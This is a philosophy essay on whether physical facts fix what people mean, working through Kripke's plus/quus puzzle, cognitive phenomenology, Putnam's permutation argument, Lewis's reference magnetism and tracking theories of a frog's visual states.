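Asking what you would say if you lived forever and had unlimited memory doesn't settle which rule you follow, because there are many ways to extend a finite person into an infinite one. Some of these people would go on adding, some would switch to answering 5 at N, and some would presumably go insane. To choose the right extension, we have to specify that the person keeps following the rule you follow now, but the original question was which rule that is.

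People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose a man always forgets to carry. Asked for 68 + 57, he writes 5 under the units, adds 6 and 5, and arrives at 115. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if he means whatever function matches his dispositions, he never gets anything wrong, because 115 is the correct answer for that function. It doesn't help to count only the answers he gives when he is sober and paying attention, because he forgets to carry then too. And if we count only the answers that agree with addition, we have assumed that he means addition.

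What about simplicity? Quus is an odd function with an arbitrary break in it, and it would be perverse for anyone watching you do sums to conclude that you were computing it. But simplicity, used in this way, is a guide for choosing between hypotheses when there is already a fact for one of them to get right. The sceptic denies that there is one. Besides, you don't seem to find out what you mean by comparing hypotheses about yourself and picking the neatest. (David Lewis and others make the bolder claim that the naturalness of addition is part of what *makes* it the thing we mean.)

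The remaining everyday answer is that you learned a rule. Perhaps you told yourself, "To add two numbers, count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push them together and count the lot." The sceptic asks what you meant by "count". Maybe you meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless it was made by joining two heaps and at least one of them had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. All your past counting fits this too. You could explain "count" by a further rule, but the sceptic can reinterpret its words too. In the words of lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, such instructions only push the problem "back a step".

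It is tempting to think that a more mathematical rule would stop this. Two laws are enough to define addition:

- Any number plus 0 is that same number.
- Any number plus the successor of y is the successor of that number plus y.

Quus breaks the second law. Since 56 ⊕ 56 is 112, the law requires 56 ⊕ 57 to be the successor of 112. That is 113, but 56 ⊕ 57 is 5. So if you had these laws in mind, and by "any number" you meant any number at all, you did not mean quus. But up to now you have applied "any number" only to numbers below 57, and quus obeys both laws when the two numbers are below 57. The sceptic can suggest that you only ever meant "any number below 57". Quine similarly changed the translation of "is the same as" to protect an odd translation of "gavagai".

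### Could a feeling contain the rule?

All these candidates leave out what it is like to mean plus. Perhaps meaning plus is an experience with its own quality, which you know by introspection, just as you know you have a headache.

Kripke takes the comparison literally and supposes that you get a particular kind of headache whenever you think of the plus sign. The headache wouldn't help you decide whether to answer 125 or 5. However distinctive it was, you could have had the same headache and answered 5, and nothing about how it felt would have shown that to be a mistake. Replacing the headache with a fainter, more intellectual experience doesn't obviously help.

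A mental picture doesn't determine how to use a word either, though it seems more promising because a picture is at least *of* something. Suppose a drawing of a cube comes to mind whenever you hear "cube". You could also take the drawing as a picture of a prism, and use "cube" for all prisms. The drawing doesn't come with instructions for its use, and if it did, you would still need to know how to apply them.

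Addition also covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, while the feeling may be gone in a second. To be the fact that you mean plus, the feeling has to rule out 5 as the answer to 68 + 57, along with every wrong answer for every other pair, including pairs whose digits would fill a library and that you have never thought about and never will. Kripke doubts that a finite mind could contain any finite state that nobody could interpret in a quus-like way. *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book in the London Review of Books, describes the wish behind the proposal. A nervous speaker would feel safe if only something in the mind set the standard for a word "in every possible case".

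But I don't think infinity can be the whole problem. The two-line definition of quus can settle infinitely many cases because its words already mean something. If a feeling doesn't already have a meaning, it needs an interpretation, and the regress of rules begins again. If it does, we want to know how it got that meaning and how the meaning covers numbers beyond N.

Kripke asks "How could it?" but doesn't prove that a feeling couldn't tell you what to say. Arif Ahmed makes this point in *Saul Kripke* (2007), in a passage that the online note *The view that introspectible mental states determine meaning* reproduces. He agrees that it is unclear how a feeling could do this, but gives the example of a pain in the hand. The pain feels as if it is *in the hand*, and it directs your attention there. It is a mystery how a mere feeling does this, but it plainly does, and "no method of projection"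 would justify you in pointing to your leg instead. Unlike the drawing of the cube, the pain doesn't seem to need interpreting. Perhaps the experience of meaning plus guides people to 125 in a similar way. Ahmed doesn't claim that there is such an experience, only that Kripke hasn't shown it to be impossible.

The example weakens Kripke's objection, since some feelings apparently direct us without our having to interpret them first. But it is less clear that the quality of the pain does this by itself. A pain in the hand makes you look at the hand, shake it and hold it still, and a functionalist will say that these tendencies are what make it a pain *there*. The pain also picks out only one place, while plus has to pick out an answer for each of infinitely many pairs of numbers. A shade of red might be a better comparison, since one experience of it seems to settle whether any given surface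 matches. But a matching surface is one that would look the same, and nothing similar connects the experience of meaning plus with the numbers 68, 57 and 125.

A defender can ask less of the feeling by separating two jobs that Kripke's question combines, setting the standard that makes 125 correct and getting you to say "125". Pain seems to do something like both, but a feel of meaning plus would only need to set the standard. Pitt thinks that unconscious brain processes have no content, and that conscious thinking gradually trains them to produce suitable results, as practice trains a pianist's fingers. On this view, the machinery that works out 68 + 57 is neither adding nor quadding by itself, but does well or badly by a standard that the conscious thought sets. This explains how the man who forgets to carry can mean addition and still be wrong, which the dispositional theory couldn't explain.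 But it assumes that the conscious thought sets the standard of plus.

### "It just can"

Galen Strawson's answer to Kripke is short. He says cognitive experience can make a thought determinate because, as Pautz quotes him, "Such is its power." For most thoughts, Strawson adds, the experience also needs the right causal surroundings. A thought about the number 2 doesn't, which suits his account because numbers have no causes or effects. Strawson also says that if God could apprehend the experience in his mind and knew the causal circumstances, God would know what he was thinking about.

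Pautz formulates the idea as the thesis that, for at least some properties that consist in having a state with a certain cognitive feel, there is one content that, necessarily, anyone with the property consciously believes or desires. For example, anyone with a certain feel thereby believes that two plus two equals four, and not that two quus two equals four. Kripke treats the experience as a raw feel, like a headache, with no content of its own, while Strawson holds that the content is built in. Many philosophers think the same of vision. On their view, when you see something round, your experience already presents roundness, and you don't have to interpret a blank sensation as round.

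Vision gives us a reason to think that experience can have built-in content. But the content visual experience most plausibly has, such as shape and colour, is content it presents to us, whereas the values of plus for enormous numbers are not present to anyone's mind.

Pitt also argues that if PLUS and QUUS are different concepts, as they must be for the puzzle to make sense, and if concepts are types of experience, then a person can tell by introspection which of the two is occurring. Pitt thinks the question of how an experience can be about addition at all has no answer and needs none, and compares it to asking how pain can hurt or how a smell can be musty and not fruity. Pitt admits that some readers will be "disappointed (or annoyed)" to hear that the experience just is about addition.

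But hurting is what pain is like, so a full description of what pain is like already includes the hurting. Unlike mustiness, being about addition has consequences for sums that nobody will ever do, so it goes beyond what the moment is like. Pitt's reasoning is valid, but it depends on the claim that concepts are types of experience, which is the claim the sceptic wanted a reason to believe.

Most people who think that two plus two is four, and then that two quus two is four, will notice some difference by introspection. The second thought is slower and stranger, and it may bring the number 57 to mind. But these differences may come from the unfamiliar word, the effort, and the definition of "quus", which we learned a few minutes ago and which uses the plus sign. A fair comparison would involve someone who has meant quus-N since childhood and learned it as easily as we learned to add. This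 person has done the same homework, says the same words silently, and feels the same small satisfaction at getting "4". The theory implies that their thought still feels different from ours. But neither of us could compare the two thoughts, since each of us has only one of them.

Pitt could fairly reply that we know our pains without comparing them with anyone else's. If meaning plus is an experience, having it may be enough to know it, and the native speaker of quus just has a different experience. I think this reply makes the view consistent, but it adds no evidence that the experience covers numbers larger than N.

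Philip Goff, whom Pitt cites on this point, applies the puzzle to physicalism. He adapts Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red. Goff's Mary knows every physical fact about what happens inside a man's head as he hears and understands a sentence containing "plus". She still can't work out whether he experiences the word as meaning plus or quus. She would learn this only by gaining access to his experience. Goff concludes that people who believe in this kind of experience will find it extremely hard to be physicalists.

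Mary's ignorance before she gains access is plausible, and it supports the insufficiency premise, at least for facts inside the head. (Goff restricts her knowledge to those facts because he assumes that consciousness depends only on what is inside the head. A tracking theorist would want her to know about the man's surroundings and history too.) But gaining access might not enlighten her. If the man's experience were a raw feel, like a headache, sharing it would leave her as ignorant as before. So the story illustrates the experience premise for those who already accept it, but gives Kripke's sceptic no reason to accept it.

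### What kind of thing is the feel of plus?

Pautz raises a dilemma for the view. Either the feel of meaning plus is identical to some ordinary physical or functional property, or it is something beyond all such properties.

If the feel is a functional property, having it might simply be having a state that interacts with your other beliefs, your experiences and your behaviour as a belief that two plus two equals four does. Kriegel is attracted to a related view, on which the relevant experiences are a special kind of tracking. The feel would then fix the content because it is one of the functional facts that fix it. But the functional facts are facts about finite dispositions, causes and history, and those seemed to fit quus-N as well as plus. Adding that one of them has a feel doesn't help. Someone like Fodor or Lewis, who sees no special feeling in these functional states, accepts the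 same facts about roles and causes. So if those facts solve the finitude problem for Kriegel, they solve it for Fodor and Lewis too, and cognitive phenomenology isn't what solves it. Horgan, Graham and Tienson can't take this option because they say the functional facts leave content open.

The feel might instead be a property of the brain alone. Pautz asks us to imagine altering a baby's brain for a few seconds so that it is in whatever state goes with an adult's feel of thinking that two plus two equals four. Nothing else about the baby changes. The baby can't count and has no other thoughts about numbers, so it would be very odd to say that it briefly believed that two plus two equals four.

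The same example is awkward for anyone who thinks the feel alone is enough for the belief, whether or not the feel is physical. Charles Siewert responds that the case is impossible, because thoughts of this kind come only as part of a larger mental life. That sounds right about thoughts, but Pautz asks why it should be true of *feels* if these are separate from sensations and abilities. Seeing and hearing are separate, so people can have one without the other.

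Pautz also suggests a reply for the defender. On some views of physics, electric charge is distinct from the tendency to attract and repel, but nothing could have charge without that tendency. Likewise, the feel of plus might be distinct from the ability to count but unable to exist without it. This reply makes the baby case impossible, but it adds another necessary connection that nobody can explain. And if having the feel requires an ability to count, which is finite, it is harder to be confident that the infinite part comes from the feel.

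### Laws that dangle

The remaining option in the dilemma is that the feel is *primitive*, meaning it can't be reduced to anything physical or functional. Pautz thinks Strawson, Horgan and the others must really believe this.

Something in the brain presumably brings about even a primitive feel. So there has to be a principle that whenever a person is in a certain physical state, that person has the feel of plus and not the feel of quus. Nothing in physics explains this principle, and nothing in the physical state makes it a better match for plus than for quus. Pautz calls such principles "danglers", a term he takes from J. J. C. Smart, because they hang off the rest of our theory without being part of it. Dualists and primitivist physicalists both need many of them, which is why Pautz finds both views uneconomical.

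This objection is weaker than it looks, because Pautz's own theory has danglers too. He thinks sensory experience is irreducible, so his theory requires principles connecting brain states with colours, sounds and pains. He hopes a handful will be enough, because sensory qualities vary systematically. He complains that cognitive phenomenology requires all of those plus "a whole slew" more.

A defender could also hope that the laws are systematic. If the feel of a thought is built up from the feels of its concepts, we would not need a separate law for every thought, only laws for the simple concepts and some principles for combining them. There could be a handful of these or thousands, depending on how many simple concepts there are, and Pitt admits he isn't sure which concepts are simple. So I don't think anyone can count the danglers on either side.

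Pitt also points out that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that physics is no worse for accepting basic facts about elementary particles. But physicists accept their basic laws because a few of them predict a great deal. A law connecting some brain state with the feel of plus predicts that people in that state mean plus, which is the fact it was meant to explain.

### Meaning plus without a feel

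If we accept basic facts about what people mean, it isn't obvious that those facts have to involve feelings. On Brentano's view that intentionality is basic, they don't. Pautz credits Paul Boghossian with noticing, in 1989, that this view answers Kripke's sceptic. The sceptic asked for a fact that makes 125 correct, and "I meant plus" is such a fact. This reply fails only if the sceptic is entitled to insist on a fact described in other terms.

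Kripke considered this answer and thought it desperate, because it leaves the primitive state completely mysterious and doesn't explain how a state of a finite mind could contain the answers to infinitely many questions. Both complaints are reasonable, but they apply just as much to Strawson's primitive experience. So his view seems to have the same problems as the answer Kripke considered, and it also has to claim that the primitive state has a feel.

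The best argument for the extra commitment is that it makes the primitive state less mysterious. We already know that experiences exist, and we know what ours are like by having them, so a defender can claim to appeal to something familiar, whereas Boghossian's primitivist merely posits a state. Knowing experiences this way might also explain how we know what we mean. Pautz replies that direct acquaintance doesn't have to be with a feeling. Bertrand Russell thought we could be acquainted with such things as two and two making four, which presumably doesn't feel like anything.

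Another way to connect feel and content is to say that having the feel of believing that two plus two equals four *consists in* consciously standing in the belief relation to that content. This explains why the feel and the content always occur together. But then the claim that the feel fixes the content no longer explains anything, because the content is already part of the feel. Any explanation has to come from whatever relates the thinker to plus rather than quus, and on this view there is nothing that relates the thinker to one rather than the other.

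James Ross's 1992 article "Immaterial Aspects of Thought" gives another argument that doesn't appeal to feelings. Ross held that some thinking is determinate in a way that no physical process can be, and concluded that such thinking can't be wholly physical. His examples are formal operations such as adding, squaring and inferring by *modus ponens* (from "if p then q" and "p" to "q"). Adding settles every case. A physical process has only finitely many stages, and whatever it does is compatible with infinitely many functions that differ in other cases. More observations won't help, because the process itself doesn't single out one function.

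A pocket calculator illustrates Ross's point. With an eight-digit display, it gives the right answer to 68 + 57 and an error message for 99,999,999 + 1. It could be computing addition and running out of room, or correctly computing a function whose second answer is "error". We say that it adds, apparently because its designers meant it to. Ross thought that we can't describe ourselves in the same way. If nobody ever really adds or reasons by *modus ponens*, then no one has ever given a valid argument, including any argument for that conclusion. The sceptic also has to understand addition to define quus.

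A physicalist can reply that Ross focuses too much on the machine's output and too little on how it works. An ordinary adding circuit handles each column of digits in the same way and passes the carry along. No component checks whether a number has reached 57, which is a good physical reason to deny that the circuit computes quus. One can also build a bigger adder by attaching more copies of the same part, so there is some sense in saying that the small one adds as far as its size allows. Ross would answer that nothing in the small circuit determines that adding "more of the same part" is the right way to extend it, so quus-N is still not ruled out. But it isn't clear that immaterial thinking avoids the same problem. Kripke's sceptic didn't limit his challenge to physical facts, and if a circuit doesn't settle how to go on, we need an explanation of how an immaterial act of thought does.

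## Cats and cherries: swapped reference, and naturalness as an answer

Undetached rabbit parts are at least in the same place as the rabbit, but Hilary Putnam showed that we can reinterpret a language far more wildly, so that "cat" refers to cherries, without changing which sentences are true. The best-known reply comes from David Lewis, who thought that some things are better suited than others to be what our words and thoughts are about. If Lewis is right, facts that have nothing to do with experience would help to settle what we think, which threatens the insufficiency premise.

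### Shuffling what the words refer to

Imagine a world that contains only a cat, a cherry and a mat, named "Felix", "Ruby" and "Mat". The language has two predicates, "is a cat" and "is on". Felix is on Mat, and nothing else is on anything.

We can assign each object another object as its *image*. The cat's image is the cherry, the cherry's image is the mat, and the mat's image is the cat. This assignment is a *permutation*, which means that every object is the image of exactly one object. We then reinterpret the language so that each name refers to the image of whatever it referred to before, and each predicate applies to the images of the things it applied to before.

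| Word | Old interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | the cat | the cherry |
| "Ruby" | the cherry | the mat |
| "Mat" | the mat | the cat |
| "is a cat" | applies to the cat | applies to the cherry |
| "is on" | relates the cat to the mat | relates the cherry to the cat |

The swap changes the reference of every name and predicate without changing the truth value of any sentence. "Felix is a cat" is still true, because "Felix" now refers to the cherry and "is a cat" now applies to the cherry. "Ruby is a cat" is still false, because "Ruby" now refers to the mat, and "is a cat" doesn't apply to the mat. "Felix is on Mat" is still true, because "Mat" now refers to the cat and "is on" now relates only the cherry to the cat.

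Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, sketches the general proof. On the old interpretation, n names a, and "n is F" is true if a is one of the Fs. On the new one, n names the image of a, written φ(a), and the sentence is true if φ(a) is one of the images of the Fs. No two objects share an image, so φ(a) is among the images of the Fs exactly when a is among the Fs. The simplest sentences therefore keep their truth values. Sentences built from them with "not", "and" and "or" do too, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. Sentences with "everything" and "something" also keep their truth values, because a shuffle leaves the same objects to talk about.

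Quine made a similar point with his *proxy functions*. A proxy function gives each object its own stand-in, and one can then take all talk about the objects as talk about the stand-ins. The stand-ins can come from outside the original collection, and could be numbers, for example.

The table describes only one situation, and one might hope that the shuffle would come to light if Felix got off the mat. Putnam's own example, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), deals with this. He reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" by letting the reference of "cat" and "mat" vary with the circumstances:

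- If some cat is on some mat and some cherry is on some tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" applies to trees.
- If some cat is on some mat but no cherry is on a tree, the two words apply to cats and mats.
- If no cat is on a mat, "mat" applies to quarks, and nothing that "cat" then applies to is ever on a quark.

The sentence is true in the first two situations and false in the third, just as in ordinary English. But the real world is of the first kind, so on this interpretation "cat" actually refers to cherries. Putnam proved that one can reinterpret a whole language this way, with every sentence still true in exactly the same possible situations. Evans could attack the rabbit-part interpretation by finding sentences it got wrong, such as "That is a white rabbit", but Putnam's interpretation gets no sentences wrong.

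### "Just more theory"

The argument shows that the truth of our sentences doesn't settle what our words refer to. To conclude that nothing settles it, we must also assume that an interpretation is correct if it makes our sentences true. Putnam used arguments of this kind, in *Models and Reality* (1980) and elsewhere, against the idea that even an ideal scientific theory might be false. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) reconstructs the reasoning with a detective who says that Jack the Ripper did various things, so that the name refers to whoever did them. If all our words got their reference this way at once, they would refer to whatever made our total theory true. But almost any consistent theory is true on countless interpretations, provided the world contains enough things, so our theory could hardly fail to be true.

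The obvious remedy is to appeal to causes, since cats regularly cause people to say "cat" and cherries don't. Hartry Field had suggested that reference is a particular causal relation, R. According to *Reason, Truth and History*, a review in the London Review of Books, Putnam replied that his argument applies to the word for R as much as to any other. Suppose we add the sentence "Words refer to what they are causally connected to" to our theory. An interpretation that makes "cat" refer to cherries can also reinterpret "causally connected" so that the new sentence is true, which on this view makes the causal constraint "just more theory".

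Lewis answers that this objection rests on a misunderstanding of what a constraint is. The proposal was that words must be causally connected to the things they refer to, not just that the sentence about causal connection must come out true on some reading. An interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries breaks this constraint, however we reinterpret the word "causally". Lewis concedes that a sceptic who is allowed to challenge every word of the answer will always win the debate. But the answer could still be correct, and its words could have determinate reference because of the constraint they describe.

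Putnam thought otherwise because he held that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". On this view, any constraint on reference would have to come from something we say or think, which would itself need interpreting. Lewis agrees that this leads to disaster and concludes that we don't decide what settles reference.

The exchange doesn't favour experience over causes. If someone proposes that the feel of a thought fixes its reference, Putnam can say that "feel" is one more word to reinterpret. But Putnam exempted people who claim that the mind grasps its objects directly, objecting only that their view is unscientific. Lewis couldn't see why they deserved the exemption, and asked why it should be better to have a cat called Nana in the grasp of our "noetic rays" than to hold her in our hands. If Lewis's answer to Putnam works, it works for both physical and phenomenal constraints.

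### Better and worse things to refer to

Lewis looked for a constraint in the things we refer to, an idea he took from G. H. Merrill. He preferred this to relying on causes. He thought that when we refer to something through its causal connection to us, we do so because we think of it under a causal description, and Putnam could reinterpret that description like the rest of our theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains Lewis's view that for any set of actual and possible objects, however mixed, there is a property that a thing has if and only if it belongs to the set. Very few of these properties make the things that have them genuinely alike, and Lewis calls those few *natural*. The most natural are the ones physicists discover, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them from these.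 Being a cat takes a very long definition, but most properties would take a far longer one. Being *grue*, which means being green before a certain time and blue after it, is less natural than being green.

*Reference magnetism* is the view that, other things equal, our words and thoughts refer to the more natural of the candidates that fit our use of them. Use can still outweigh naturalness. For example, Lewis manages to refer to an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, because he describes it.

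Naturalness also favours some objects over others. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, compares a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of air and other matter that is always a few steps behind him. Density and chemical composition change abruptly at Bruce's edges but not at the chunk's, so Bruce is a much better candidate for reference.

This gives Lewis a reply to the permutation argument. To say what "cat" applies to after the shuffle, we first have to say what cats are and then add that we mean their images. Williams argues that if the shortest definition of the ordinary reference in fundamental terms has n symbols, the only definition we have of the shuffled one has at least n + 1. But he points out that some shuffled interpretation might have a shorter definition that nobody has noticed. The two square roots of −1 are mirror images of each other in the theory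 of complex numbers, so swapping them may not make the definitions any longer, though we could probably accept indeterminacy there.

The same might be true of rabbits, which is more worrying. In a footnote, Lewis says that undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem "only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves". His comparison of Bruce with the chunk suggests that undetached parts are less eligible than rabbits, since most of them have no sharp edges where they join the rest of the rabbit. The comparison helps less against stages, which have all the rabbit's edges at the moment they exist and were already the strongest rival to rabbits. So reference magnetism works best against the strangest interpretations and may not rule out Quine's original ones.

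### How Lewis finds out what someone believes

Lewis preferred to explain thought first and language afterwards. A person has many inner states with typical causes and effects, and the problem is to work out what each state is about. His answer is that a person's beliefs are those assigned by the best interpretation of these states. Which interpretation is best is an objective matter, so no actual interpreter is needed.

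One requirement is that the interpretation make sense of the subject's behaviour. In a simplified version, an interpretation consists of two functions. C(w) is how probable the subject takes the possible world w to be before any evidence, and V(w) is how good the subject finds w. When evidence arrives, the subject updates C. An action is rational if no alternative has a higher expected value. The interpretation *fits* if, whatever evidence the subject received, the subject would do something that is rational under the interpretation.

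Fit alone leaves far too much open. Consider two worlds that are alike in all the subject's evidence and behaviour, but in the second, everything the subject never observes is horrible. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

| | Sensible C | Sensible V | Perverse C | Perverse V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | 0.09 | +10 | 0.01 | −10 |
| Secretly horrible world | 0.01 | −10 | 0.09 | +10 |
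| Total probability | 0.10 | | 0.10 | |
| Contribution to expected value | 0.8 | | 0.8 | |

The perverse interpretation swaps the two worlds. The total probability and the contribution to expected value stay the same, so it recommends the same behaviour in every circumstance. But it describes someone who thinks the horrible world much more likely than the ordinary one and is delighted about it. This is in effect the permutation argument with possible worlds in place of cats and cherries.

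Lewis therefore adds a principle of charity, which he also calls "humanity". The best interpretation assigns people the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived their life. It can still assign them false beliefs if their circumstances have misled them. The perverse interpretation fails this test because it assigns beliefs and desires that nothing in the subject's life makes reasonable.

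Lewis also uses charity to exclude quus. He defends what he calls the naive solution, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and "quadding" means doing something different. This requires an objective sense in which all cases of adding are alike and cases of quadding aren't. Lewis says that quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since it means doing one thing *or* another depending on the size of the numbers. You can intend to quadd, but only if you say or think something that favours it. If nothing favours either, you count as intending to add.

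This directly answers the problem of finitude, because the comparison between the two functions doesn't depend on our dispositions, which stop at N. The answer is less clear for the man who always forgets to carry. The function that matches his answers is only somewhat unnatural, and Lewis admits that the trade-off between fit and naturalness is vague.

### What naturalness is and why it matters

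Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Van Fraassen (1997), in a paper also titled *Putnam's Paradox*, calls the position "anti-nominalism", because it holds that classes are real and that some are natural and others arbitrary. Lewis replies that physicists already claim to discover which properties mark real similarities. When they found that neutrinos are not all alike, they learned of a real difference between neutrinos, not just that different neutrinos belong to different classes, which is trivially true of any two things.

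Physics is less helpful with arithmetic, because its list of basic properties includes mass and charge but not addition. We also can't just compare the lengths of definitions, because length depends on which words we start with. Lewis points out that we can make any theory, however complicated, look simple by inventing one predicate that is true of things only in worlds where the theory holds. Similarly, someone who started with quus as a basic term would need an extra clause to define plus. So Lewis needs addition to be more natural than quus independently of anyone's vocabulary. This additional assumption is very plausible, but Williams grants it only for the sake of argument. Williams also leaves open whether a property like being human has any finite definition in microphysical terms.

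Horgan and Graham ask why the naturalness ranking, if it exists, should affect what anybody means. Pautz answers on Lewis's behalf that reference simply *is* a relation that involves naturalness, and we can't ask why a thing is identical to itself. We can still ask why the word "reference" refers to that relation. On Lewis's theory, it does so because the relation is the most natural candidate that fits our use of the word. Pautz argues that this isn't a vicious circle, and he seems to be right. But a theory that ranked candidates in some other way might also imply that "reference" refers to the relation it describes, so this result is not much evidence that Lewis's theory is correct.

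A better defence would connect naturalness to something we already have reason to care about, as Williams does with simplicity. For Lewis, the laws of nature are the regularities in the best system for describing the world, and a system is good partly because it is simple. The best theory of a language could likewise determine the facts about meaning. Pautz thinks that, for mental content, Lewis instead derives the preference for natural contents from charity. It is more reasonable to believe that all emeralds are green than that they are all grue, so we should take people to believe the former. Brian Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* also holds that naturalness affects meaning only through what it is rational to believe.

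The disagreement matters because of another argument in the same paper by Williams. The permutation argument modifies an interpretation we already have, which is why the result always looks more complicated than the original. Williams instead builds an interpretation from scratch, using Leon Henkin's theorem that every consistent first-order theory is true on some interpretation. Suppose a theory consists of two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". We introduce the names "Fido" for a dog and "Betsy" for a non-dog, let them refer to the numbers 0 and 1, and let "dog" apply only to 0. Both sentences are then true, but about numbers. The same method works for everything we believe, provided it is consistent.

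This interpretation isn't a modified version of the ordinary one, so we have no reason to expect its definitions to be longer. The ordinary definition of "dog" has to define dogs in terms of quarks, and it gets longer as the physical world gets more complicated. The arithmetical one doesn't have to mention quarks. Williams concludes that if the world is complex enough and our language simple enough, our words might determinately refer to numbers. Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, calls worlds where this happens "Pythagorean", but argues that Williams is wrong to assume that the arithmetical interpretation is independent of fundamental physical properties. Williams's later paper, *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2015), still finds "implausible commitments" in Lewis's use of naturalness and considers alternatives.

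Pautz thinks charity easily rules out the arithmetical interpretation, because someone who sees a square thing has evidence that a square thing is there, not evidence for some complicated claim about numbers. Weatherson also thinks that Lewis's theory, correctly understood, escapes Williams's challenge. But the arithmetical interpretation applies to perceptual reports such as "That is square" too, so Pautz's reply works only if something other than interpretation settles that the person's evidence is about squares.

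### Karl and the round thing

Pautz argues that Lewis never explained where this evidence comes from. His example is Karl, who is looking at something round and reaches for it. Two interpretations make sense of what Karl does. On the first, he wants a round thing, and believes that there is one in front of him and that he will get it by reaching. On the second, he has a basic desire for a saucer of mud, and believes that there is one in front of him and that he will get it by reaching.

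Charity seems to favour the first interpretation. Karl has an experience as of something round, so it is more reasonable for him to believe there is something round than to believe there is a saucer of mud, and a basic desire for mud would be unreasonable anyway. But this assumes that his experience is of something round. Pautz, like many philosophers, thinks that what an experience is like corresponds to what it represents. So to know what Karl's evidence is, we have to know what his experience represents, which is another question about content. If we could interpret his visual state as an experience of a saucer of mud, it would be reasonable for him to believe there is one.

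Lewis hints that a state typically caused by round things is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. Pautz replies that beliefs and unconscious processes in Karl's brain also track round things without being experiences. He also argues, from research on perception and the brain, that what an experience is like depends on what happens inside the subject and not on the experience's usual causes. Lewis also cannot work out Karl's experiences from Karl's beliefs, because he has already used the experiences to determine what Karl believes.

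Pautz's own proposal, *phenomenal functionalism*, is to take sensory content as basic rather than explain it in other terms. It is a basic fact about Karl that he has an experience as of something round. His beliefs and desires are then the ones that the best interpretation assigns him, given his history of experiences and the causes and effects of his states. We can't reinterpret everything at once, because his experiences are the same on every interpretation. Any interpretation on which Karl is thinking about a cherry-like stand-in, or a number, must fit the fact that something looks round to him.

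Putnam also came to think that experience was important here. According to Ludwig's *Putnam sur l'expérience consciente*, Putnam thoroughly revised his argument in 1994 after questioning one of his assumptions about conscious sensory experience and its role in justifying beliefs.

The theory applies even if Karl is a brain in a vat. He doesn't move, but he has experiences of reaching for something round, and he tries to reach. The best interpretation is that he falsely believes something round is in front of him. The word "round" in his language might get its meaning from his thinking "round is *that* shape" while attending to a shape he is hallucinating.

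Pautz agrees with Horgan, Graham and Tienson that the physical facts, at least as physics and functional psychology describe them, do not settle what we think, and that determinate content depends on consciousness. He has to reject only the experience premise of the argument's three premises. His later work keeps to this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as still limiting phenomenal intentionality to sensory states in 2021 and leaving the rest to rational interpretation, and it cites a 2024 paper among those that support the moderate theory or something close to it.

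Experience does much less to determine the content of arithmetical thoughts than of Karl's thoughts about shape. Karl can see that something is round, but everything anyone has seen while counting fits plus and quus equally well. Pautz says that "2 + 2 = 4" gets its content from how people use it, from its place in their reasoning, and from naturalness. Use and reasoning are finite, so naturalness has to exclude quus-N, as it did for Lewis. The doubts about naturalness therefore apply to Pautz's solution too. He also admits that "best interpretation" is nebulous and that his theory is incomplete until someone says what makes an interpretation best.

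This makes it less obvious why determinate thought should require experience. Pautz imagines a community of zombies, creatures that resemble us physically as much as possible but have no experiences. He argues that because they have no experiential evidence, charity can't rule out the deviant interpretations, so their beliefs, if they have any, are massively indeterminate. But by his own account, charity covers both attitudes that are reasonable given a person's evidence and attitudes that are reasonable whatever the evidence. A basic desire for a saucer of mud is unreasonable in either a zombie or a human being. If the preference for plus over quus also holds whatever the evidence, it should hold for zombies too. Pautz could answer that this preference has no effect until something has connected the zombies' other thoughts to the world. He would then have to show that light reaching a zombie's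 eyes, and the use its brain makes of that light, can't make that connection.

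## The frog and the fly: causes, functions and biological purpose

Tracking theorists think that an animal's inner states can be about the world without conscious experience, and they often use a frog as a test case for their theories.

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its field of view. In a pond this is usually an insect, which the frog eats, but the frog will also snap at a BB pellet that flies past. Some state of the frog's visual system links the moving shape to the flick of the tongue, a mechanism that Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described in 1959. Philosophers disagree about whether that state represents a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing.

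The answer determines when the frog makes a mistake. In this table, the beetle is small, dark and moving, and the headset shines the right pattern of light into the frog's eye when nothing is there.

| If the state means | Fly | Edible beetle | Pellet | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Correct | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| Food | Correct | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| Small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
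| Pattern of light | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

If causes or biological functions settle which row is right, then physical facts fix a content in at least one case. A defender of the insufficiency premise would have to explain why physical facts can't do the same for our thoughts.

### Too many causes

The simplest tracking theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. This makes mistakes impossible. If a pellet triggers the frog's state, pellets are among its causes, so the state represents pellets too and the frog was right to snap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. On the simple theory, this person isn't wrong either, because the paper caused the thought.

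Pitt divides the difficulty into three problems:

- **Properties that always occur together.** Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are the standard example, and a fly brings undetached fly parts with it in the same way.
- **Wrong causes.** Horses cause people to think "horse", but so do zebras in the mist and donkeys in the dark. If all of these count, the thought means "horse or misty zebra or dark donkey or ...". Fodor named this the *disjunction problem*.
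- **Intermediate causes.** A cow causes a thought about cows by reflecting light, which stimulates the retina, which affects the visual brain. The chain also runs back past the cow to its parents and eventually to the Big Bang. Galen Strawson calls the question of which link the thought is about the *stopping problem*.

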